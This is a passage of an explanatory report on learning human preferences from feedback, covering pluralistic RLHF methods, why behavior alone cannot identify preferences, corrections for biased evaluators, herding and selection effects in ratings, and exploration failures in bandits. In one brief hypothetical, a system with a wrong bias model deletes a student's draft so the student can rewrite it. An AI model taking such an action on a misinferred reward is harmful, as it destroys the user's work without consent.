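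*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that a limited number of two-way comparisons per person is not enough in general to identify the underlying types of user, even with infinitely many people. Rankings of three or more answers are enough, even if they are incomplete.

The gains from clustering look much bigger in simulations than with real raters. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters and found that replacing the pooled model with separate models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. The pooled model was easy to beat because it did worse than chance. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used the votes of 21 real raters on summaries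 of Reddit posts. Their pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and their two cluster models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three are barely better than guessing, so these results are weak evidence of what a good personalized model could do.

If everyone has to share a model, the developer can protect whoever does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward for each group and trains one model to maximize the lowest expected reward of any group. The motive is egalitarian, but the result depends on where each group's reward scale starts, which comparisons don't reveal. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret of any type of user, where regret is how much worse the shared model is for that type than its own best model. Adding 10 to all of a type's utilities leaves its regret unchanged, so the result no longer depends on where the scale starts.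 Both rules ignore group size, so a group of 1% gets as much protection as a group of 30%, and someone has to decide which groups count.

Another approach preserves the split of opinion. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of weighted reward models so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer an answer matches the share of raters who do. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the models that prefer A should have 60% of the total weight. The developer can then train an assistant on each reward model and show users several answers, let users choose an assistant, or pick one at random according to the weights.

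This doesn't require raters' identities, but it needs several votes on each pair, and many datasets keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues found that two to four reward models matched the splits in four datasets better than any single model that always sides with one answer. Such a model is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, the set represents several distinct points of view. But matching the votes on pairs doesn't guarantee that the right share of models ranks each answer first.

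Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. That share can't be worked out from pairwise votes, but the votes do put an upper limit on it. Anyone whose favorite is A will vote for A against every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed A's lowest share of the vote in any pairing. Kim and colleagues find this limit for each answer and make the answer's probability proportional to it.

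In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the new method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while standard RLHF gave some films nothing. However, the new method's picks beat a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The new method was also harder to manipulate. When a group misreported its preferences, its favorite film's probability rose by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF and by about 0.1 points under one version of the new method.

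The remedies lead to different results in the recipe example:

| Method | Data needed | Result | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | Anonymous votes | A for everyone | Large groups, even if they care little |
| Sign estimator | Anonymous votes | A for everyone | The majority of votes on each pair |
| Average of each type's rewards | Votes labeled by type | B for everyone | People with strong or very consistent preferences |
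| Personal or clustered models | Several votes per identified rater | A for 70%, B for 30% | Anyone whose type the system recognizes |
| Smallest maximum regret | Known types, or rankings that reveal them | A 20% of the time, B 80% | The group with the most to lose |
| Pairwise calibration | Several votes per pair | Reward models split about 52 to 48 | Each side, according to its votes |
| Proportional policy | Anonymous votes on all pairs | A 52% of the time, B 48% | Each answer's supporters |

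The last two methods miss the true 70/30 split because they treat each vote as a fixed preference. Users without allergies care so little that they often vote for B, which makes B's support look larger than it is.

### One model or many?

Gârbacea argues that personalizing helps people with minority tastes without hurting anyone else. A shared model suits someone badly on formality, level of detail and tone if they are in the minority on all three. If 60% of people prefer the common style on each of these, and the three preferences are independent, only 22% are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a set of tests for personalized text.

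Dividing raters into clusters can leave some users worse off, because each model has less data to learn from. When Aouad and colleagues fitted clusters to their digital twins, two clusters did better than a single pooled model, but performance got worse with three or five. Personalization also carries risks that accuracy scores don't measure. Gârbacea warns that a system that has learned a user's tastes can infer their politics or health, tailor persuasion to their weaknesses, and keep confirming what they already believe.

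A shared model is easier to audit, since inspectors can test the same system that everyone uses. It also works for new or anonymous visitors, whose type the system doesn't know. Shirali and colleagues add that a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. But a shared model can also narrow opinion. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

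Gârbacea would allow personalization on value-laden topics only if users can see and correct what the system has inferred. Some needs, such as avoiding allergens, don't require a personal reward model. The assistant could ask whether anyone in the household has an allergy and keep the reply in its context for the next recipe. That works because users know the answer and have little reason to hide it, which is less likely when the question is about their politics or emotional state.

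## How does feedback depart from what people want, and can it be corrected?

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes, but real feedback also contains errors that consistently go in one direction. A diner orders dessert out of habit and regrets it every time. A reader prefers the chatbot answer that flatters her, and a reviewer who got a free drink adds a star. To correct such errors, a system has to estimate their direction and size, but often the only evidence is the feedback that contains them.

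### Why behavior alone can't identify preferences

Suppose a diner orders the fish on every visit. She may like fish and order what she likes. She may hate fish and order whatever she likes least. Or she may not care what she eats and order the fish for no reason. All three explanations predict the same future orders, so we can't tell which is right by watching her for longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the behavior π, where

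p(R) = π.

For the rational diner, p picks the action with the highest reward, and R is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. For the perverse diner, p picks the action with the lowest reward, and R is −1 for whatever she does. For the indifferent diner, R is 0 everywhere and p produces π regardless of the reward, so with this planner every reward function is consistent with her behavior.

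More data can't solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The potential loss is also large. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function consistent with the person's behavior.

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the far-fetched ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The rational explanation and the perverse one differ by only two minus signs, so they are about equally complex. The three explanations above are also close to the shortest possible, because they need little more than a description of the behavior.

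An explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Their results also depend on a programming language in which operations like flipping a sign are short.

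The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity. Let β measure how consistently a person chooses the better option:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

The choices depend only on the product βd. A person with β = 2 and a utility gap of 1 therefore behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and a gap of 2, or one with β = −1 and a gap of −2. Developers usually set β to 1 for everyone. Few would object to assuming β is positive, but assuming it is the same for everyone is riskier, because it treats careful raters as people with strong preferences.

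If the system knows β, random mistakes can be useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that someone who always picks the better option reveals nothing about how much better it is. If someone with β = 1 picks A over B 60% of the time, A is better by about 0.4, and if they pick it 75% of the time, A is better by about 1.1. Barnett and colleagues found that asking the less rational of two people was often more informative. But the system must know each person's β in advance, since it can't infer β from the comparisons alone.

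### Which assumptions work?

People routinely infer each other's preferences. Someone who sees a man running after a departing bus will assume that he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, about what others want and how they fail to get it. An AI system needs some of these assumptions too.

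Researchers usually assume that people are rational apart from random errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example where this fails. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People usually underestimate how long their work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A system that allows only for random errors can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

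Researchers have also built specific biases, such as shortsightedness or false beliefs, into their models of user behavior. But assuming the wrong bias can cause harm. If a system attributes the student's behavior to a strong preference for immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing all night, then delete the draft so that the student can write it again. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward function. In some settings, even a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward.

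Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the bias from data instead. They simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Each kind of agent also had a noisy version that made random errors.

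A neural network then learned how each agent planned, on the assumption that the agent planned the same way in every grid. This assumption doesn't rule out the perverse explanation, so Shah and colleagues added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. In the other, they assumed that the agent was close to rational, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to match the agent's actual behavior. They scored the inferred rewards by the share of the available reward that someone could earn by planning perfectly for them.

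| Assumption about the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational with random errors | 79.7% |
| Bias learned, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Bias learned, agent close to rational | 86.4% |
| Bias learned, neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows the identification problem. With neither assumption, the network learned almost nothing about the rewards but predicted behavior best. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that assumed near-rationality. A system can therefore predict people's choices well without having learned what they want.

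Shah and colleagues were cautious about learning biases because neural networks plan only approximately. For the perfect planner, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the networks recovered about 87%. But the exact method assumed that the agent made no errors, and its score fell to 8.7% when the agent was rational but noisy. It still scored at least 87% for the agents that were biased but not noisy. In these grids, allowing for noise was much more important than modeling the bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that eventually reaches the best square shows where that square is, however odd the route. The study did not include real people, who don't always get that far.

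### When evaluators report the wrong winner

Simple models of bias make exact corrections possible. In a *dueling bandit*, the system repeatedly picks two options and asks an evaluator which is better. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, let p be the true probability that A beats B, and η (eta) the probability that the evaluator reports the true winner. The evaluator then names A with probability

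q = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p),

which gives

p = (q − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1).

Suppose A truly wins 80% of the time. An evaluator with η = 0.9 names A 74% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 names A only 32% of the time. The formula recovers 80% from either figure. So someone who is usually wrong can be as useful as someone who is usually right, as long as the system uses the correct η for each. An evaluator with η = 0.5 names A half the time whatever the truth is, so their answers are useless.

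When the system combines estimates from several evaluators, it weights each by (2η − 1)². The weight is 0.64 when η is 0.9, 0.36 when η is 0.2 and 0.04 when η is 0.6. Tang, Zhou and Huang prove that regret is sublinear when the system knows each evaluator's η, and that their bound on regret gets worse as the average weight falls.

If the system doesn't know η, it can use its current guesses about the evaluators to estimate the options, use those estimates to improve its guesses, and repeat. Tang, Zhou and Huang prove that regret then grows at the same rate as before, apart from a bounded error. In their experiments, the algorithms reduced regret by up to 86.9% compared with existing methods.

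But the ambiguity in the perverse diner example also arises here. Replacing every p with 1 − p and every η with 1 − η leaves q unchanged, so the comparisons fit equally well if the ranking is reversed and the evaluators are mostly wrong. The system needs something else to choose between the two rankings, such as an initial assumption that most evaluators are right.

The model also gives each evaluator a single η for all comparisons. This doesn't fit someone who always prefers the longer answer, since they will be right only when the longer answer is better.

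A more serious problem is that the model allows for only one true ranking. In the recipe example, a system that starts from the majority's ranking could give the allergic users an η near 0 and count their votes for the allergen list as strong evidence against that list.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use a related method to train language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote between two answers the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates how often each annotator matches a hidden "true preference", then gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. They say this hidden preference isn't meant to impose one correct answer. Still, an annotator who often disagrees with the others will get a low reliability score, whether she is careless or has different needs. Asking her the same questions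 again would help show which is the case.

### Prejudice and familiarity

Some biases depend on the option being rated instead of the evaluator. Suppose reviewers take a star off every restaurant in a poor neighborhood. If the best restaurant is there but a worse one elsewhere gets higher ratings as a result, a system that relies on the ratings will keep recommending the worse one, and its regret will grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

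In *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022), Carpentier, Giraud and a colleague show how to correct biased feedback when the bias is a fixed penalty on one group of options. They assume that an option's value depends on attributes such as price and cuisine in the same way for both groups. The system can then estimate the penalty by comparing the two groups' ratings after accounting for these attributes. Over T rounds, worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), instead of the square root of T typical with unbiased feedback. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Much of the difference comes from the trials needed to measure the penalty.

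A bias can also grow as people get used to an option. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models the average feedback on an option as its true value multiplied by a factor that depends on how often the system has already chosen it. In the simplest case, the factor is the option's share of past choices. Suppose restaurant A is worth 1 and restaurant B is worth 0.8, but the system has chosen B 70% of the time. Then the average feedback is 0.3 for A and 0.56 for B. A system that treats this feedback as the true values will choose B more often, which makes the bias worse. Faw and colleagues prove that a standard bandit algorithm can have linear regret in this model.

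Their solution is to try the remaining options in turn and drop an option once it is clearly worse than another. When A and B are tried equally often, their feedback is 0.5 and 0.4, which ranks them correctly. This doesn't require knowing how familiarity affects feedback, but the system has to control which option each user tries, which a restaurant site usually can't do.

### Errors that shrink over time

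Most of these corrections assume that people's errors follow a fixed pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect behavior treats the way people choose as fixed, although people may still be learning what they like. Someone new to wine may not notice until her tenth bottle that she dislikes oak, so her early ratings are misleading and her later ones should be more accurate.

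Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, asked whether such improvement makes learning easier. They consider options that vary continuously, such as the length and formality of an answer, with a single best combination. In round t, an error of any kind can shift the utility gap between the two options by up to

C × t^(a−1),

where C is a constant and a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the limit falls to a tenth of C by round 100 and a hundredth by round 10,000. With a = 1, it never falls.

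They prove that no algorithm, even one given the value of a, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the larger of √T and T^a. If a is 0.5 or less, the errors don't change this rate, since regret can grow as √T even with perfect feedback. If a is 0.75, then over 10,000 rounds T^a is 1,000, ten times √T. If the errors never shrink, regret grows linearly with T.

The proof constructs pairs of situations with different best options, but with utilities so close that the permitted errors can hide the difference. An error of size C × T^(a−1) is allowed in every round up to T, and the system can lose about that much each time, or about C × T^a in total. Other researchers have found similar limits when an adversary can deliberately distort feedback by the same total amount. Cheng and colleagues take this as a hint that gradual improvement may not make the problem easier, but they don't claim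 it as a proof because the earlier work used different assumptions about the options.

Cheng and colleagues also developed an algorithm that matches the limit up to logarithmic factors. It adjusts its choices in small steps, and takes smaller steps when errors shrink slowly, so that a few misleading answers can't change its choices much. Setting the step size this way requires knowing a. Without that knowledge, a system that takes very small steps to guard against errors will learn more slowly when the feedback is accurate. The experiments used only simulated users, so they don't show how quickly real people's errors shrink.

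### The upvote experiment

Ratings may not improve over time if later users see the earlier ones. A highly rated comment may attract more upvotes because it is good, or because people follow the crowd. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news-sharing website. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments to start with an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote, or no artificial vote.

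The fake upvote raised the likelihood of positive ratings by 32% and comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Since comments were assigned to groups at random, their quality couldn't explain these increases. This influence of earlier ratings on later ones is called *herding*.

The fake downvote led to more downvotes, but also to more upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting an unfair score. The two effects roughly canceled out.

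Taylor (2013) summarizes his own study in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* and discusses whether the fake votes changed people's opinions or just drew in people who were already more positive. The researchers could follow the same users across many comments, and they found that the fake votes increased turnout but saw little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. Within groups of users, the share of upvotes changed, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. The size of the effect may not carry over to other sites, since it depended on the topic and on whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy.

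### Herding on the average rating

Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, studied how herding affects a system that learns from ratings. (This is a different Tang.) In their models, a restaurant gives each visitor a good experience with probability θ, which is the same for everyone. The visitor then leaves a good or bad rating. The system receives the ratings but cannot observe the experiences, and its goal is for as many visitors as possible to have a good experience.

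In the first model, visitors are influenced only by the average rating so far, ρ (rho), which is the share of ratings that are good. A simple case is

P(good rating) = w × θ + (1 − w) × ρ,

where w is the weight people give to their own experience.

Let θ be 0.7 and w be 0.5. If early luck has raised the average to 0.9, the next rating is good with probability 0.8, which is below the average, so the average tends to fall. If the average is 0.5, the next rating is good with probability 0.6, so the average tends to rise. The average can only settle at 0.7, the true value.

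Herding of this kind still slows learning. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many ratings when they are unbiased, but about 16 times as many when visitors give their own experience a weight of only 0.25.

The average doesn't always settle at the true value. Suppose a charming host makes visitors more generous, so that the probability of a good rating is 0.1 + 0.5θ + 0.4ρ. If the true value θ is 0.7, the average settles at 0.75. But a system that knows this formula can work backwards from 0.75 to 0.7.

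Tang and Ho use this idea in a bandit algorithm. It converts each restaurant's average rating into an estimate of θ, adds a bonus for restaurants with few ratings, and picks the restaurant with the highest total. Its regret is sublinear as long as any rise in the average rating increases the chance of a good rating by less than that rise. The algorithm needs a model of how the population responds to past ratings, which Tang and Ho suggest learning from market research or experiments.

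*Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the strength of herding while the system is running. If users give past ratings a weight of α, the regret bound grows with 1/(1 − α), so it is twice as large at α = 0.5 as without herding, and ten times as large at α = 0.9. Regret can still be linear if the system can't estimate α accurately enough. The estimate depends on seeing how users respond to different past ratings for similar options. A platform could get cleaner evidence by varying the displayed ratings at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did, although this would deceive some users.

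### When the number of ratings matters too

People may reasonably trust an average of 500 ratings more than an average of two. Tang and Ho's second model takes this into account. Visitors treat each earlier rating as one piece of evidence about the restaurant, and their own experience as m pieces. After n ratings with an average of ρ,

P(good rating) = (mθ + nρ) / (m + n).

Let θ be 0.7 again and m be 1, so visitors give their own experience the same weight as one stranger's rating. The first visitor leaves a good rating with probability 0.7. If she does, the second visitor leaves a good rating with probability (0.7 + 1) / 2 = 0.85. If she leaves a bad one, that probability is 0.7 / 2 = 0.35.

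For the second visitor, this model is identical to the first with w = 0.5. The two differ for later visitors because, in this model, the weight of a visitor's own experience falls with every new rating.

| Earlier ratings | Chance of a good rating, first model | Chance of a good rating, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, good | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10, of which 9 good | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 100, of which 90 good | 0.80 | 0.90 |

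In the second model, an average of 0.9 after 100 ratings will barely change, because the next visitor is almost certain to follow it. An average of 0.5 would be just as stable. The average settles in the long run, but its final level depends heavily on the first few visitors.

Tang and Ho prove that this level is a random draw from a Beta(mθ, m(1 − θ)) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Here it is Beta(0.7, 0.3), which has a mean of 0.7 but is concentrated near 0 and 1. The restaurant has a 43% chance of ending up with an average above 0.9 and a 27% chance of one below 0.5. A worse restaurant, where only half of visits go well, has a 20% chance of ending up above 0.9.

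A larger m makes this less severe. The standard deviation of the long-run average falls from 0.32 when m is 1 to 0.14 when m is 10 and 0.05 when m is 100, but it stays above zero for any finite m.

The full history of ratings is no more useful than their average, because the order of the ratings carries no information. A good rating followed by a bad one has probability 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, and a bad one followed by a good one has probability 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. Longer sequences of the same length are also equally likely if they have the same number of good ratings. So even an endless list of ratings reveals only the long-run average, which is a single random draw.

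No algorithm can therefore achieve sublinear regret in this model. However many ratings arrive, there is always some chance that the better of two restaurants will look worse, and a system that relies on the ratings can then recommend the wrong one indefinitely. Unlike in the first model, knowing exactly how θ relates to the ratings doesn't help.

Tang and Ho give policing as another example. If officers stop more people in areas with many past crime reports, they will produce more reports there, and the police may be unable to learn the true crime rates from the reports.

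It's unclear how closely real users follow this model. Muchnik and colleagues added only one vote to each comment, so comparing their groups doesn't show how herding changes with the number of votes. The model also treats good and bad ratings symmetrically, but users on the news site tended to correct the fake downvotes. A site where users do this may recover from an unlucky start more easily than the model predicts, though the fake upvotes suggest it would be slower to recover from a lucky one.

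### Hiding earlier ratings

The impossibility result applies only if every visitor sees the earlier ratings. Tang and Ho therefore consider a system that hides these ratings from the first T^α visitors, where T is the total number of visitors and α is between 0 and 1. With a million visitors and α = 0.5, this is 1,000 people.

During this first stage, the system runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and shows each visitor a restaurant without its ratings. Tang and Ho assume these visitors report their own experiences honestly. Each rating is then as informative as the one before, and unusually good or bad early ratings average out. For a restaurant with θ = 0.7, the average of 500 such ratings is typically within about 0.02 of the true value. After this stage, the system recommends the restaurant it chose most often and shows the ratings again. Herding may still distort the new ratings, but the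 system no longer relies on them.

The average loss per later visitor shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people in the first stage. Since α is less than 1, those people also make up a shrinking share of all visitors as T grows, so total regret is sublinear. If tastes or restaurants change, though, the system would occasionally have to hide the ratings from new groups of visitors.

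Tang and Ho call this a toy example. Visitors who see no ratings on the site may have heard about the restaurant from friends or read about it elsewhere, in which case their reports won't be independent. Tang and Ho assume that everyone follows the recommendation, but a diner who sees a restaurant without any ratings may well pick one that has them.

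## Why can a better option stay untried?

A restaurant site gets no information about places where nobody eats, even if every diner reports honestly and accurately. The first person to try an unpromising place takes a risk for the benefit of later diners. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, point out that this burden may be unfair, and that users left to themselves tend to choose options that are familiar or already have good reviews.

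### The two-option example with all results public

In this report's opening example, option 1 is a bistro whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Option 2 is an odd new restaurant, worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the site now publishes every result.

The first user expects a value of 0.5 from the bistro and 0.4 from the new restaurant, so they go to the bistro, and everyone learns its actual value. If that value is below 0.4, the second user tries the new restaurant, and from then on everyone knows both values and picks the better one. If it is above 0.4, which has probability 0.6, the second user also goes to the bistro. This reveals nothing new, so every later user makes the same choice and nobody ever tries the new restaurant.

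When the bistro's value is above 0.4, it averages 0.7. There is still a 40% chance that the new restaurant is worth 1, in which case each user loses 0.3 on average. From the third user on, the expected loss per user is therefore

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072.

Over 1,000 users, expected regret is about 72. If the first two users had each tried a different restaurant and everyone after them had picked the better one, total expected regret would have been 0.5, however many users followed.

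If the bistro turned out to be worth 0.7, the second user would have no reason to try the new restaurant, because she would lose 0.3 on average. Each later user would gain 0.12 on average from her trying it, so their combined gain would exceed her loss once three more people had arrived, but she would get none of that gain. More transparency wouldn't help, because everyone already knows everything that anyone has learned.

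### The general theorem

Slivkins proves that this kind of failure is common. Suppose users choose between two options, see all past results, and each pick the option with the higher expected value. Then the probability that nobody ever tries the less promising option is at least the gap between the options' prior expected values. This bound holds even if rewards are noisy, and even if one option's value carries information about the other's.

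The proof uses option 1's expected lead over option 2, given everything known so far. In the example, this lead starts at 0.1. Each new result may raise or lower it, but the average change is zero. If users could predict a fall, they would already have lowered their estimate. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

If we stop at the first user who chooses option 2, or after the last user if nobody does, the lead at that point still averages 0.1 by the optional stopping theorem. Users choose option 2 only when the lead is zero or negative, so the positive average must come from the cases where nobody chooses it. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the lead can't exceed 1 in those cases, and their total probability must be at least 0.1.

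The true probability that nobody tries option 2 in the example is 0.6, so the guarantee is loose. The lead averages only 0.3 in the cases where nobody tries option 2 and −0.2 in the others. The overall average is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1, as the proof requires.

Leaving option 2 untried does no harm if it is worse. Slivkins shows that regret still grows linearly with the number of users if the two values are independent and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Results from option 1 then carry no information about option 2, so users will sometimes ignore an excellent option forever. The guaranteed minimum loss can be very small. In a version of the result that covers the restaurant example, it is only 0.0005 per user, while the actual loss is 0.072.

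### When users don't need to explore

Sometimes people can learn enough about one option by trying another. If diners knew that the values of two restaurants added up to 1, they could tell which was better after a single visit to either.

Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when pure exploitation succeeds in problems with finitely many possibilities. The obstacle is a *decoy*, their term for an alternative state of the world in which an option that is really worse keeps its real average reward but is the best one available. Suppose the bistro is worth 0.6 and the new restaurant 1. A world where the bistro is still worth 0.6 but the new restaurant is worth 0 is a decoy, because people who eat only at the bistro can't tell the two worlds apart.

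If there is a decoy, users who start with one noisy result from each option have some chance of getting stuck on the worse option forever, and regret grows linearly. Without one, regret is sublinear, but almost any reasonable algorithm would also succeed. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in most of the standard bandit problems without user-specific information. They also cite research showing that exploitation can work well when very many options are nearly optimal, which may be closer to choosing among thousands of films.

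### When an option gets only a few tries

When experiences are noisy, people may abandon a good option after trying it. Suppose the better of two restaurants gives diners a good evening 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, and each starts with one review. There is a 12% chance that the better restaurant starts with a bad review and the other with a good one. If diners then go by average ratings, they never return to the better restaurant, because its average stays at zero and the other's can never fall that low.

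Starting with more reviews reduces the risk of abandoning the better option, but only slowly. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies options too close in quality for the initial reviews to separate them reliably. It proves that the probability of never returning to the better option is at least proportional to one over the square root of the number of initial reviews, so a hundred times as many reviews reduce this minimum only tenfold.

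They also considered users who don't just go by the average. Pessimists, who assume that an option with few reviews is worse than its average, get stuck at least about as easily. Optimists assume that such an option is better than its average, which makes failure less likely, but no fixed degree of optimism rules it out. Even a small share of optimists can collect enough reviews of the better option for everyone else to start choosing it.

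People who make several choices have a reason to explore for themselves. For example, someone who asks an AI tool for an image may try a few prompts, keep the best result and tell others what worked. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether many small explorations like this are enough to find the better option. They can be if each option always gives the same result and a user keeps the better of two attempts, because the first user will try both options.

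Exploration usually still fails when results are noisy. The model has two options, and each attempt either succeeds or fails and carries a small penalty. Suppose any success rate is equally likely at first for a new prompting method, and its first three attempts fail. Its estimated success rate is then 20%, and one success would raise it only to 33%. If a rival method has an estimated rate of 50%, a user with two attempts gains nothing by trying the new one, because even a success wouldn't make it the better choice for the second attempt. The researchers prove that regret is linear whether users care about their total, best or worst result. Their lower bound on the probability that exploration fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts per user, so the result is weakest for people who experiment a lot.

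### Reviews from people who expected to like it

So far, a diner's experience has been a fair sample of what other diners could expect. That changes when people choose partly by private taste. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, study a single product whose quality Q is either 1 or 0, with equal probability. A customer's utility from buying it is

u = θ + ζ + Q − p,

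where θ (theta) is the part of her taste that she knows beforehand, ζ (zeta) is the part she discovers afterwards, and p is the price. She uses past reviews to estimate the probability that Q is 1, and buys if her expected utility is at least zero. Her own review then depends only on u. Earlier reviews affect whether she buys but, unlike in herding, not how she rates.

Suppose the product is bad and free, ζ is always zero, and θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Customers leave a positive review if their utility is at least zero. If people are almost certain that the product is good, nearly everyone gets it and half the reviews are positive. If they are almost certain that it is bad, only those with a positive θ get it, and all the reviews are positive. The same bad product therefore gets better reviews when people expect it to be bad. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *selection effect*.

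Experiments by Hu, Pavlou and Zhang found this pattern in online reviews. People who already valued a product highly were more likely to buy it and tended to review it well. Among buyers, those with extreme opinions were more likely to leave a review.

Customers can correct for selection if they see every review and every decision not to buy, in order. They can then work out what each earlier customer believed, which tastes would have led someone to buy at that point, and how much to discount the review. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that customers eventually learn the true quality if the keenest among them would buy even when certain that it was low. Otherwise, a run of bad reviews can end all sales, and without new reviews, customers' beliefs don't change even if the product is good. To learn this way, customers also have to know how tastes are distributed in the population and make these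 calculations correctly.

### When a summary is enough

Most sites show a summary, which hides what earlier reviewers believed. In another example from Acemoglu and colleagues, about half of the customers are enthusiasts who always buy. They like the product about 75% of the time, whatever its quality. The rest buy only if they are at least 87.5% sure that the quality is high, and they like a good product about 50% of the time and a bad one about 25% of the time. This gives the following approximate figures:

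| Who buys | Quality | Likes as a share of reviews | Likes as a share of all visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts only | Good | 75% | 37.5% |
| Enthusiasts only | Bad | 75% | 37.5% |
| Everyone | Good | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Everyone | Bad | 50% | 50% |

If the site reports likes as a share of reviews, a visitor who sees 70% can't tell whether the product is good or is a bad one bought mostly by enthusiasts. Acemoglu and colleagues show that customers may then never learn the product's quality. If the site instead reports likes as a share of all visitors, including those who didn't buy, customers do learn it. A good product that everyone buys is liked by 62.5% of visitors, while a bad one that only enthusiasts buy is liked by 37.5%.

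A summary of reviews is enough in general if the share of some kind of review is always higher for a good product than for a bad one, whatever customers believed when they bought it. If the site reports the share of each rating, this condition holds for many common distributions of taste, including the normal distribution.

Seeing the full history can slow learning down. Suppose the product is good, everyone buys it, and the site counts likes among all visitors. A customer who sees only the summary can reason that if the product were bad, most people would have realized this and stopped buying, so she has to distinguish a like rate of 62.5% from one of 37.5%. A customer with the full history knows that people kept buying, so she has to distinguish 62.5% from 50%, which takes more reviews. She can't avoid this by ignoring the details, because earlier customers also saw the details, which affected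 who bought.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when a summary of reviews and the full review history both eventually reveal the quality, the summary does so faster if higher expectations raise the share of positive reviews. If higher expectations lower that share, as they do when a good reputation attracts people who are harder to please, the full history is faster.

In the model, breaking down reviews by group always speeds learning, because it shows whose tastes the reviews reflect. Amazon, for example, has shown separate ratings of a book on climate economics from readers interested in economics and from those interested in climate science. Adding more rating levels may not speed learning, since people can change where they draw the line between a good and a bad rating. In one example, customers learned more slowly with three levels than with two.

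### The Music Lab experiment

Popularity also affects which options people try. A real market has only one history, so it is hard to tell whether a hit song succeeded because it was good or because of early luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories with the same songs.

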